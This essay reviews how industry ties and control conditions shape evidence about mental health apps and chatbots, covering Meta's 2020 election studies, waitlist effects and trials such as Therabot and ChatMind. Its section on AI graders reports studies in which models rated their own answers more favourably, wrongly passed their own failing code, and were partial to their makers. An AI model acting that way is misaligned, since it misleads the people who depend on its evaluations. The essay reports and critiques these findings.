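In *Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials*, O'Daffer, Colt and colleagues (2022) found 14 trials of the meditation app Headspace and one of its competitor Calm. Seven of the 14 Headspace trials declared a conflict involving the company, but employees helped with design, analysis and authorship in only two, and no trial clearly had company funding. The most common tie was free access to the app's paid version, which Headspace gave participants in ten trials. At least three of those ten must have declared no conflict, since only seven trials did. Researchers had preregistered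 five of the 14.

Free access to an app influences which product researchers study, even if it does not bias any single trial. O'Daffer and colleagues suggest that it explains why Headspace had 14 trials and Calm had one. Consumers may then assume that the app with the most trials is the best. Headspace improved depression in three of the four trials that measured it, but stress in only two of five. Nine of the 14 trials were too small to detect a medium effect reliably. O'Daffer and colleagues could not pool effect sizes, so the review does not show whether trials with company ties found larger effects.

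The evidence for a single product can look more one-sided. *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery* describes four studies of reSET-O, an app for people recovering from opioid addiction. The app's maker or a partner company paid for all four, and all four reported positive outcomes. In two of them, the authors declared no relevant financial interests but also listed financial partnerships. The app may work, but these studies can't establish that because none was independently funded.

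Better evidence would come from pairs of studies in which an AI laboratory and an independent team test the same effect with the same model, similar people and the same control condition. No such comparison from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. The nearest recent work is about social media research, and it measures how common company ties are without comparing results. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. It found that 49% had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could identify a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work.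 This suggests that company ties may affect which questions researchers ask, even when their findings are sound.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-documented case of company control is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns both and was then called Facebook, invited academics to work with its own researchers to study the platforms' effects on politics. Facebook (2020) promised to register the study plans in advance, publish the findings openly and admit an outside observer, so that people could check that it "didn't hide any of the results". Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta credited them with "full operational and intellectual independence".

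The observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the work rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about the details in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics had final say over study design, methods and the interpretation of results in the papers. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, would not let the academics test newly invented features, and kept the raw user data.

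Wagner described two episodes that could be innocent or not. After the journal *Science* accepted one paper, an academic regretted the lack of data on who follows whom, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. The academic remembered Meta refusing. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers answered precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In the second episode, the experiments that Meta's researchers recommended finishing first were also the ones they expected to show the smallest effects. The resulting headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. But these experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, so the academics had their own reasons to agree.

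A more serious problem, which emerged later, was that the control condition in one experiment had changed while the experiment was running. Guess and colleagues compared users given a reverse-chronological feed with a control group that kept Facebook's normal algorithmic feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which made the algorithm look protective. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, partly to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues' paper did not mention these changes.

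Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59.1, or 41% lower. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% and left the chronological feed alone, the algorithmic feed's share without them would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, which is 22% lower than the chronological feed's. This is only a rough illustration, because Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthy news differently and their period did not exactly match the experiment's.

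Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it did during the study, and Meta and its partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a press report relayed in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. An editor at *Science* saw no need for a correction but cared how people cited the paper before the next election. Guess and colleagues had themselves written that a different ranking system might have given different results. These replies are reasonable, but they don't address the complaint that reviewers and readers had no way of knowing about the changes.

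Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's changes to installing air filters in factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. The comparison suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the experiment, but there is no evidence of that motive. Meta was reacting to false claims of voter fraud. Meta's control also didn't stop the project from publishing unwelcome results. Another of the project's papers concluded that the feed algorithm increases ideological segregation, and a letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), objected that the evidence did not show this.

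Preregistering a study of an AI product does not stop the company from changing the product during the study. Guess and colleagues' preregistration covered their experiment but not the algorithm. Random assignment still made the comparison of the two feeds fair, but one of those feeds was temporary. A chatbot trial would have the same problem if the company updated the chatbot partway through or tightened its safeguards for a few weeks.

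Outside evaluators who test AI models before release are in a similar position to the Meta academics. They may have no conviction about the product and take no payment, but they need the laboratory's permission to see the next model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that social media researchers who fear losing data access may be less willing to publish, and report that X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Even without threats, if a company gives access to evaluators whose methods tend to find few problems, the published record will still favor the company, even when every evaluator works honestly.

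### Which result the researcher wants

A developer usually hopes for a large effect in a product study and no effect in a risk study, so knowing that a researcher has an interest is not enough to predict the direction of the bias. The same set of design choices can favor either result.

| Choice | Makes a significant effect more likely | Makes it less likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Latest version with a tuned prompt | Older or more restricted version |
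| Participants | Trained to use it | Left to work it out |
| Comparison | Nothing, or a poor alternative | A good alternative |
| Duration | Long enough for the effect to appear | Too short |
| Sample | Large | Small |
| Statistical test | Lenient | Strict |

Product trials and risk studies need different scrutiny because a small sample affects the developer differently in each. If a model gives novices a medium-sized advantage (d = 0.5), a trial with 25 people per group has only about a 40% chance of detecting it. An underpowered product trial will probably disappoint the company that ran it, but an underpowered risk study will probably reassure everyone, so the developer can benefit from carelessness in a risk study.

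Bak-Coleman and colleagues found such a difference in the thresholds used for statistical significance. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers treated p-values below 0.1 as significant, twice the usual threshold of 0.05. In the 2020 election project, leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the result no longer counted as significant, though it would have under the well-being study's threshold. Different teams worked on the two studies, and correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the criticism applies to the lenient threshold for benefits. Still, a reader who saw only the two conclusions would get too favourable a picture of the platform.

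A laboratory may sometimes benefit from evidence that its own model is dangerous, because this is also evidence that the model is capable, which may impress investors. Staff on the laboratory's safety team may expect to find harm, and may even hope to if it would win support for their work. Readers therefore have to consider the interests of the particular people who designed the study.

Safety researchers outside the companies can have allegiances too. Someone who is convinced that companion chatbots make people lonelier believes that the control condition is better, which is researcher allegiance in the opposite direction. In therapy research, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* found that many of the researchers who compared humanistic therapy with other approaches favoured the other approaches, and that many trials used a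 version of humanistic therapy that was not a genuine treatment. A researcher who expects harm could likewise test a bare model with a prompt that no company uses, recruit the most vulnerable users, or not publish a study that found no harm.

Such a researcher has strong convictions and perhaps some money at stake, if funders prefer alarming findings. But they cannot change the product during the study or stop a rival team from testing it, while a developer may be able to do both. This makes errors in the outsider's study easier for other people to find, though it doesn't make the study more accurate.

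### AI models as graders

Researchers increasingly use AI models to score the output of other models because human experts are slow and expensive. As a result, a company can end up grading its own chatbot with its own model.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested what happens in medicine. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which came in random order and without names. For each answer the researchers calculated

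self-preference = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the self-preference is one place. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was about half that.

Because the formula compares rankings of the same answer, a model gets no credit for writing better answers than its rivals. But the comparison is with seven other models rather than doctors, and a model may favor its own answers for reasons unrelated to loyalty. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will write that dose and later mark it as correct. The score is misleading whether or not loyalty is the cause, and this kind of error would remain even if everyone at the company were neutral.

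Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that a computer program can check, which gave them an objective standard for judging the graders. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave correct verdicts 97% of the time on coding tests, but when an answer had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it wrongly if the answer was its own. On a medical benchmark without objective answers, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did. But five of the 12 graders were, if anything, harsher on their own medical answers than on those of unrelated models. A mixed panel of graders reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Using another company's model as the grader may not be enough either, because earlier work summarised in *Who Judges Matters* (2026)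 found that graders also favour models that behave like themselves.

Other results are more reassuring. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested five models as raters and found no evidence that they favoured their own output. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of pieces of writing. Self-preference disappeared when the maker of each selection was hidden, which fits the idea that much of the bias comes from familiar style. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, even when the label was false. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, however, revealing the names slightly reduced self-preference, so hiding them does not reliably remove the bias.

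Grading can bias a randomised trial when the graded work contains traces of the AI being tested. Suppose researchers test whether a chatbot helps students write better essays, and use the same model to grade the essays. Those from the chatbot group will contain some of the model's own phrasing and may score higher for that reason alone. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the bias affects only one group.

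Models used as graders can also favour the company that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a preregistered test of how models from seven companies handle controversies about their makers. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were partial to their own companies, but the test found no evidence of this in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. A laboratory that asked its own model to summarise users' complaints could get a flattering summary without anyone intending it.

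Psychologists have encountered a similar problem with questionnaires. *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?* examined a widely used test for depression and found that independent teams reported more missed cases than teams connected to the test's developers. The connected teams were more likely to use a proper translation and to keep the two assessments being compared within two weeks of each other, which might explain part of the gap. AI developers may likewise get better results partly because they know how to use their own tool.

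### AI models as users

Some studies also replace the participants with a model that plays the user, talks to the chatbot, and often rates the conversation afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely sounded frustrated or vague, so chatbots succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the models' training as helpful assistants, which asking them to play a difficult customer does not fully undo.

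In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made chatbots look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on the hardest ones. A company could therefore inflate its results by choosing tasks on which simulated users make its product look better, and a company that uses simulated users in good faith could overestimate or underestimate its product.

The effect of using simulated users is harder to predict in studies of harm. An agreeable simulated user may never push a chatbot as far as a desperate person would. It may also follow a script about delusions more faithfully than a real patient and draw out replies that few patients would ever see. An audit by a team that included the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. According to *New audit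 framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health, concerning replies were most common with simulated psychosis and mania, and tended to build up over the conversation. An audit like this can compare chatbots on identical cases that would be unethical to try on patients. The results show how chatbots respond to signs of psychosis, but a simulated user has no illness to worsen, so only studies of people can show how those responses affect someone who has it.

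## What each kind of control condition measures

Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) warned in *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials* that a trial's result can depend as much on the control condition as on the treatment. They also found little agreement among researchers about how to design control conditions. Even the same name can refer to different conditions, since an "attention-placebo" group may get health education in one trial and support and discussion in another.

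### From nothing to the best alternative

The main kinds of control run roughly from weak to strong.

| Control | What the group gets | Question the trial answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | Nothing, and no promise of anything | Does the treatment do more than time alone? |
| Waitlist | Nothing now, the treatment afterwards | Is treatment now better than waiting for it? |
| Assessment only | The same questionnaires, as often as the treated group | Does it do more than time and repeated measurement? |
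| Usual care | Whatever people in that setting normally get | Is it better than what people have now? |
| Attention or placebo control | Contact or a plausible activity, without the supposed active ingredient | Does it do more than attention and hope? |
| Matched control | The same time, attention, format and credibility, without the ingredient | Does the ingredient itself help? |
| Best available alternative | The best treatment that already exists | Should anyone switch to the new one? |

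Neither a no-treatment group nor a waitlist group receives treatment while the groups are being compared. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* explains that people on a waitlist expect treatment later, while people in a no-treatment group know that the study will not treat them. Both groups show how much people improve without treatment. Many people join a trial when they feel at their worst, so their scores tend to move back towards normal whether or not they are treated.

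An assessment-only group hardly differs from a no-treatment group if the trial uses only two questionnaires. The difference matters more if an app asks its users to rate their mood every day, because the ratings alone might change how they feel or behave.

Usual care varies from place to place. Family doctors in the United States have a guideline for helping patients to stop smoking, but they follow it inconsistently. A trial could compare a new programme with what doctors actually do, or require the doctors in the control group to follow the guideline. Requiring the guideline would probably make it harder for the programme to produce better results than the control, but the trial would show less about ordinary clinics.

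The smoking example comes from Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, the report of an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). People often call a control "strong" either because the control group improves a lot or because the control rules out other explanations for the result, and the panel separates the two. An established therapy is hard to outperform, but if a new therapy does outperform it, the trial can't show which of the many differences between them was responsible. A sham biofeedback machine, which shows patients false readings of their own bodies, may help them very little, but it rules out almost every explanation except the true readings because most patients can't tell which machine they have.

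### Adding up the parts

People in a treatment group improve for several reasons. Some of the improvement would have come anyway. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of trials with treatment, placebo and no-treatment groups that put this share at 35% for depression. The rest can come from a specific ingredient, such as an exercise that a chatbot teaches, from attention and contact, and from expectancy. If these parts simply add up, the natural improvement is the same in both groups and cancels out, which leaves:

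observed difference = specific ingredient + attention and contact + expectancy − whatever of these the control group also gets

In the earlier invented example, a chatbot's users improve by 6 points, with a standard deviation of 6. Of those 6 points, 2 are natural improvement, 1.5 come from the chatbot's exercises, 1.5 from regular contact and 1 from expecting to get better. Four research teams each test the chatbot against a different control.

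| Group | Natural | Ingredient | Contact | Expectancy | Total | Chatbot's advantage | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | | |
| Waitlist | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| No treatment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Matched chatbot without the exercises | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Established therapy | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.5 | −0.5 | −0.08 |

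The −1 for the waitlist is based on the assumption that people who are waiting for help do less to help themselves. If so, the waitlist trial shows a 5-point benefit from the chatbot, but the chatbot adds only 4 points to what would have happened without it, because waiting prevented 1 point of improvement in the waitlist group.

The effects of a real treatment's ingredients may not add up so neatly. Suppose the exercises only work for people who keep doing them, and people keep doing them because the chatbot checks in. The exercises alone might give 1 point of improvement, the check-ins alone 1 point, and the two together 4. A trial that removed only the exercises would show a loss of 3 points, and so would a trial that removed only the check-ins. Those losses add up to 6, although the whole treatment gives only 4. Both trials are correct, but no single number describes how much of the benefit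 is due to the exercises. Questionnaires can also distort the sum, because someone whose symptoms have almost gone can't improve much further, however many ingredients the treatment has.

Researchers can seldom remove one ingredient from a therapy and leave the rest intact. Freedland and colleagues describe a trial of CBT for preventing relapses of depression, in which the control group got lessons about the illness, meant to represent everything in CBT except its special techniques. Both groups had 16 sessions over eight months, but the lessons were 30 minutes shorter. In the CBT group, 87% completed at least 12 sessions, compared with 73% in the control group. The control was a different and less engaging treatment. Eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a trauma therapy that includes guided eye movements, is easier to take apart, and at least 15 trials have compared it with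 and without the eye movements. Software should be easier still, since a developer can switch off one feature and leave the rest of an app unchanged.

### What waiting lists do to results

Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) made the largest recent comparison of waitlists with usual care in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, which covers 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy had an effect of g = 0.95 in the trials with a waitlist and 0.63 in those with usual care. The gap remained after they adjusted for differences in the therapies, the participants and how the trials recruited them. In an earlier analysis, some of the same researchers estimated the difference between the two control conditions at 0.29, about as large as the average difference between antidepressants and placebo pills.

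Cuijpers and colleagues also looked at each group's change over the trial. Waitlist groups improved by 0.37 standard deviations and usual-care groups by 0.64. The therapy groups improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial (1.52 and 1.44), so they concluded that the gap probably arises in the control groups.

The response rates in Cuijpers and colleagues' analysis, meaning the share of people whose symptoms fell by at least half, fit this conclusion less well. In the control groups, 16% responded on waitlists and 19% in usual care, a difference of 3 percentage points. In the therapy groups, 42% responded in waitlist trials and 36% in usual-care trials, a difference of 6 points. The difference between therapy groups was significant only after adjustment, and Cuijpers and colleagues reasonably advise caution because they ran so many tests. Still, waitlist trials may show large effects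 partly because their participants respond better to therapy.

The word "overestimation" in the paper's title also needs careful reading. Some people in usual care get real help, so they ought to improve more than people who get nothing. A result from a waitlist trial is too high if read as the therapy's advantage over usual care. To find out whether waiting itself holds people back, researchers need to compare people on a waitlist with people who get no treatment and expect none.

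Furukawa and colleagues compared waitlists with no treatment in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014). (A nocebo makes people worse because they expect it to.) They combined 49 trials of CBT for depression, with 2,730 participants, in a network meta-analysis, which can compare two conditions that never appeared in the same trial by using a third that appeared with both. The odds of responding were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7).

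The odds ratio of 2.9 is probably too large. In the review by Cuijpers and colleagues, 16% of people on a waitlist responded, compared with 39% of people in therapy. Multiplying the waitlist odds by 2.9 would mean that 36% respond with no treatment, and few people would believe that doing nothing works nearly as well as therapy. The lower end of the interval, 1.3, would give a more believable 20%. This is a rough check, because the two reviews cover different trials.

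Furukawa and colleagues also had doubts, because too few good studies existed for the checks they had planned and the difference was no longer significant when they tried to correct for publication bias. A related analysis by several of the same researchers suggests why. In *Waiting list may be a ‘nocebo’ condition in psychotherapy trials*, Noma, Honyashiki and colleagues found a very lopsided pattern of results in trials comparing CBT with a waitlist, a common sign that disappointing small trials have gone unpublished. If those trials are missing, the published ones exaggerate CBT's advantage over waitlists, which makes waitlists look worse than they are compared with everything else. After removing 12 trials that contributed to the pattern, they got an odds ratio of 1.3 for no treatment over a waitlist, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.3.

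The controls stayed in the same order after this correction. The odds ratio for CBT was 1.6 (d ≈ 0.26) against a psychological placebo, 2.2 (d ≈ 0.44) against no treatment and 3.0 (d ≈ 0.61) against a waitlist. Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) later searched for trials up to January 2019 and report in *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* that people responded more often with no treatment, a pill placebo or a psychological placebo than on a waitlist. So waiting probably does make some people less likely to improve, but by much less than the figure of 2.9 implies.

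One proposed reason is that people on a waitlist put off changing. *The Other Side of the Coin* suggests they may give up their own ways of coping because they have been promised something better. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* mentions a trial in which some smokers disliked having to wait and decided to quit later. The other proposed reason is disappointment. Cunningham and colleagues describe how people who miss out on help they hoped for may become resentful and try less hard.

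Waitlist groups do worse than no-treatment groups, which fits postponement better than disappointment. Disappointment alone should make the no-treatment group do worse, because people who will never get the treatment have more reason to be disappointed than people who will get it in two months.

Most of this research is on depression, and the pattern varies between disorders. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* pooled trials for a range of disorders and found effects above 0.94 in waitlist trials, while effects against usual care ranged from 0.22 to 1.13 depending on the disorder. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* found that group therapy had a significant effect of 0.89 against a waitlist or minimal attention, but its effects against usual care (0.28) and active controls (−0.12) were not significant. *The efficacy of psychological interventions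 for anxiety in Parkinson’s disease* instead found a larger effect against usual care (0.67) than against a waitlist (0.35). That analysis included 11 trials and the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to subtract a standard amount from every waitlist result.

### Placebos that match the treatment

A placebo for a conversation is harder to match to the treatment than a placebo pill, which can look exactly like the drug. It has to be another conversation, and researchers can unintentionally make it shorter, duller or less competent than the treatment.

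Placebo-style controls in behavioural trials tend to be less credible and less engaging than the treatment, which Freedland and colleagues call a common drawback. As a result, people in the control group may skip more sessions or drop out more often.

In the invented chatbot example, a placebo with half the contact and half the expectancy would leave the chatbot an advantage of 2.75 points (d = 0.46), compared with d = 0.25 for a fully matched placebo. Both trials could be called "placebo-controlled", so readers could not tell from that term alone how well the placebo was matched.

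Even when the placebo is well matched, a therapy's small advantage over it has two possible explanations. The therapy's special techniques may add little to a good conversation with a trained person. Or a placebo with a trained therapist, full-length sessions and no banned topics may have become a decent therapy, containing some of the ingredient it was supposed to leave out.

### The case for weak controls

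A trial that compares a treatment with no treatment or a waitlist shows whether the treatment is better than nothing. Critics complain that it shows only this, but sometimes this is what a researcher needs to know. Freedland and colleagues point out that comparing a treatment with another one, even a weak one, cannot show whether the first has any effect at all.

Weak controls also suit first trials because they need fewer people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented chatbot's effect, a team would need about 24 people per group with a waitlist and about 250 per group with a matched control. A small team that starts with the matched control will probably miss the effect and may drop a useful idea. According to Freedland and colleagues, Mohr and colleagues argue that abandoning something that works is the more harmful mistake early in research, while adopting something that doesn't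 work is more harmful later, when health services are deciding what to buy.

For many people, the realistic alternative to a new treatment is very little care. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes that long waits are normal for persistent pain in Britain's National Health Service, so a waitlist control there can fairly represent ordinary care. A health service deciding whether to offer an app to people who are already waiting can't learn the answer from a trial that compares the app with an elaborate placebo no clinic would use.

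A strong control can hide a useful effect. The hypothetical chatbot does slightly worse than established therapy, but it gives people a 4-point benefit they would not otherwise have had, perhaps at a fraction of the price. A report that it "failed to outperform" therapy would be true but would mislead anyone who can't get therapy. For such cases, Freedland and colleagues recommend a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a cheaper or more convenient treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a margin set in advance.

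They go further and suggest that in the long run it won't matter whether a treatment offered only attention and placebo effects, because better treatments will replace it. This is reasonable for a research programme that keeps improving its treatments, but less comforting to someone who pays for a specialised chatbot today when a free one would give the same attention.

Self-reported outcomes also weaken the case for usual care as the control. *Should we reconsider the routine use of placebo controls in clinical research?* generally favours usual care for practical decisions, but recommends a placebo when biased reporting could easily produce the wrong answer. Mood questionnaires are clearly at risk of such bias when the people filling them in know they got the new app.

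### Choosing a control by the purpose of the study

The NIH panel's main rule is to choose the control that best answers the trial's main question. The panel distinguishes questions about whether a treatment works at all, how well it works compared with a relevant alternative, and how or why it works. It warns that a control suited to one of these questions is unlikely to suit the others.

Researchers following the panel's procedure first decide what stage their work has reached, write down the main question and pick the control best suited to answering it. They consider obstacles such as ethics and cost only after making that choice. If they can't use the best control, even in a modified form, and no other control would let them answer the question, they should reconsider the study, because a more convenient control would test a different question. Finally, they state what the chosen control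 leaves unanswered.

Under the panel's rule, researchers sometimes should not match the groups. Suppose an established therapy takes six sessions and a new one takes ten. Stretching the old therapy to ten sessions would give both groups the same amount of contact, but the trial would no longer compare the therapies as clinics deliver them. The panel would keep the original lengths and acknowledge that the older therapy might have done better with four more sessions. The panel is also wary of adding a second control group to satisfy everyone, because this costs more and can produce results that are hard to interpret.

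In *Control conditions for randomised trials of behavioural interventions in psychiatry* (2017), Gold and colleagues base the choice of control on how far a treatment has developed and on the risk to patients. Leaving severely depressed people untreated for three months is much riskier than asking mildly stressed students to wait. Gold and colleagues also argue that anyone who compares drugs with talking therapies should take the controls into account. In *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?*, every drug trial used a placebo pill, while the therapy trials used 14 waitlists, 28 forms of usual care and 20 other controls. Ranking the two kinds of treatment by effect size would therefore partly reflect differences between their controls.

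The advice for software is less settled. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* recommends stricter controls for more novel products, which seems to contradict the advice to start testing new treatments with weak controls. The two are compatible if "novel" means that a product isn't based on a proven therapy. Decades of CBT trials provide evidence for an app that delivers standard CBT. That evidence applies less to a chatbot that improvises its replies, so the chatbot needs a strict test before anyone relies on it, even if its first small trial used a waitlist control.

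Under these frameworks, researchers fit the control to the question, but they also choose the question. A company can follow the panel's advice by asking whether its product is better than nothing and using a waitlist as the control. The panel mentions that people who run head-to-head trials may have a stake in one side, but its procedure includes no check on who benefits from the choice of question.

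A weak control rules out few of the possible explanations for a result, while a wrong control can't test the claim the researchers are making. A waitlist is weak but suitable for a first test of whether a chatbot has any effect. It is the wrong control for a claim that the chatbot's special training makes it better than an ordinary one. In studies of harm, even a demanding control can be the wrong one. If two companion chatbots make their users lonelier by the same amount, a well-matched trial of one against the other will find no difference. A company can't use that result as evidence of safety, because the trial tested only whether one chatbot is worse than the other.

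## Control conditions in trials of mental health chatbots

Researchers have compared mental health chatbots with waiting lists, questionnaires, workbooks, group therapy and other chatbots, and some studies have had no comparison group. One trial tested the same product against two controls, and the benefit measured against one nearly disappeared against the other. Reviews that compare results across trials mostly do not find that the measured benefit depends on the control.

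### Therabot and its waiting list

Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College that runs on a large language model, so it writes its own replies instead of choosing them from a script. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a trial of it in 2025, which Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes as the first trial of a therapy chatbot of this kind. They recruited 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day to talk to it, and for another four they could use it without prompts.

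The Mental Elf's blog post about the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, gives the average fall in scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| Fall in PHQ-9 score since the start | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Dividing the 3.5 points by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6.1, gives an effect size of roughly 0.58. The reported effect sizes for anxiety were d = 0.84 after four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 after eight. Those for worries about weight were 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) and 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18).

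Only seven people dropped out, so the trial is good evidence that getting Therabot immediately is better than waiting for it. The design can't show why, because Therabot users got therapy exercises, attention, daily prompts and the knowledge that they were in the treatment group, while people on the waitlist got none of these and may have put off helping themselves. Staff also read Therabot's replies after they were sent and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a bad reply, so the trial tested Therabot under human supervision.

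Heinz and colleagues knew that a treatment group usually hears more from the researchers than a waitlist group does. According to The Mental Elf, they planned equal contact where possible. Equal contact controls for emails and assessments, but not for the six hours the average user spent talking to Therabot.

Nearly all of the difference between the groups arose in the first four weeks. In the next four, Therabot users improved by another 1.80 points and people on the waiting list by 1.59. This pattern would result from a treatment that works quickly, a treatment that depends on daily prompts, or brief optimism among people who had just received a new app.

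In a passage quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the Therabot team writes that companion chatbots can be very engaging, but that nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms. The team wants therapy chatbots to combine proven techniques with "important nonspecific factors", meaning things that most therapies share, such as warmth and attention. If attention is meant to be part of the treatment, it makes sense to count its effect as part of the benefit. But to show that a specially trained chatbot treats people better than an ordinary one, the trial would have needed a group that used an ordinary one.

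A waitlist control is easier to defend if the question is how much Therabot helps people who now get no care. Jacobson, the senior author, says there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and hopes that AI can support the many people outside the care system.

The publicity went further than the trial's design allows. Dartmouth reported that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, but that figure is the change among Therabot users, without the control group's change subtracted. If the 7.93-point drop is 51%, users started at about 15.5 points, and people on the waiting list who started from the same score improved by about 27%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore happened without Therabot. Jacobson, whose laboratory has been developing Therabot since 2019, also said that the results were comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy.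 Nobody in the trial was assigned to cognitive therapy, so the comparison is with patients in other studies.

Studies without a control group can't separate a chatbot's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the company Slingshot AI, followed 305 adults who used a chatbot designed for mental health, without a comparison group. They presented the study as a test of feasibility, and the design is reasonable for that purpose. But in the Therabot trial, scores in the waiting-list group fell by 4.22 points in eight weeks, and in a study like Hull and Zhang's, an improvement of that size could be wrongly credited to the chatbot.

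### ChatMind against ChatGPT

ChatMind is an app that delivers solution-focused brief therapy, in which people describe a problem and work out small steps towards solving it. Kuta and colleagues asked one group to complete three ChatMind sessions a week for three weeks, some lasting about 10 minutes and some about 30. They asked a second group to treat ordinary ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot and talk to it about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least 10 minutes each time. The third group only filled in the questionnaires at the start and end, and was told not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

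The analysis covers 147 of the 185 people who enrolled, with 44 in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in the questionnaire group. In the table, a positive effect size favours the first group named, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | ChatMind vs questionnaires only | ChatGPT vs questionnaires only | ChatMind vs ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
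| Depression and its effects on daily life (ODSIS) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
| Anxiety | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

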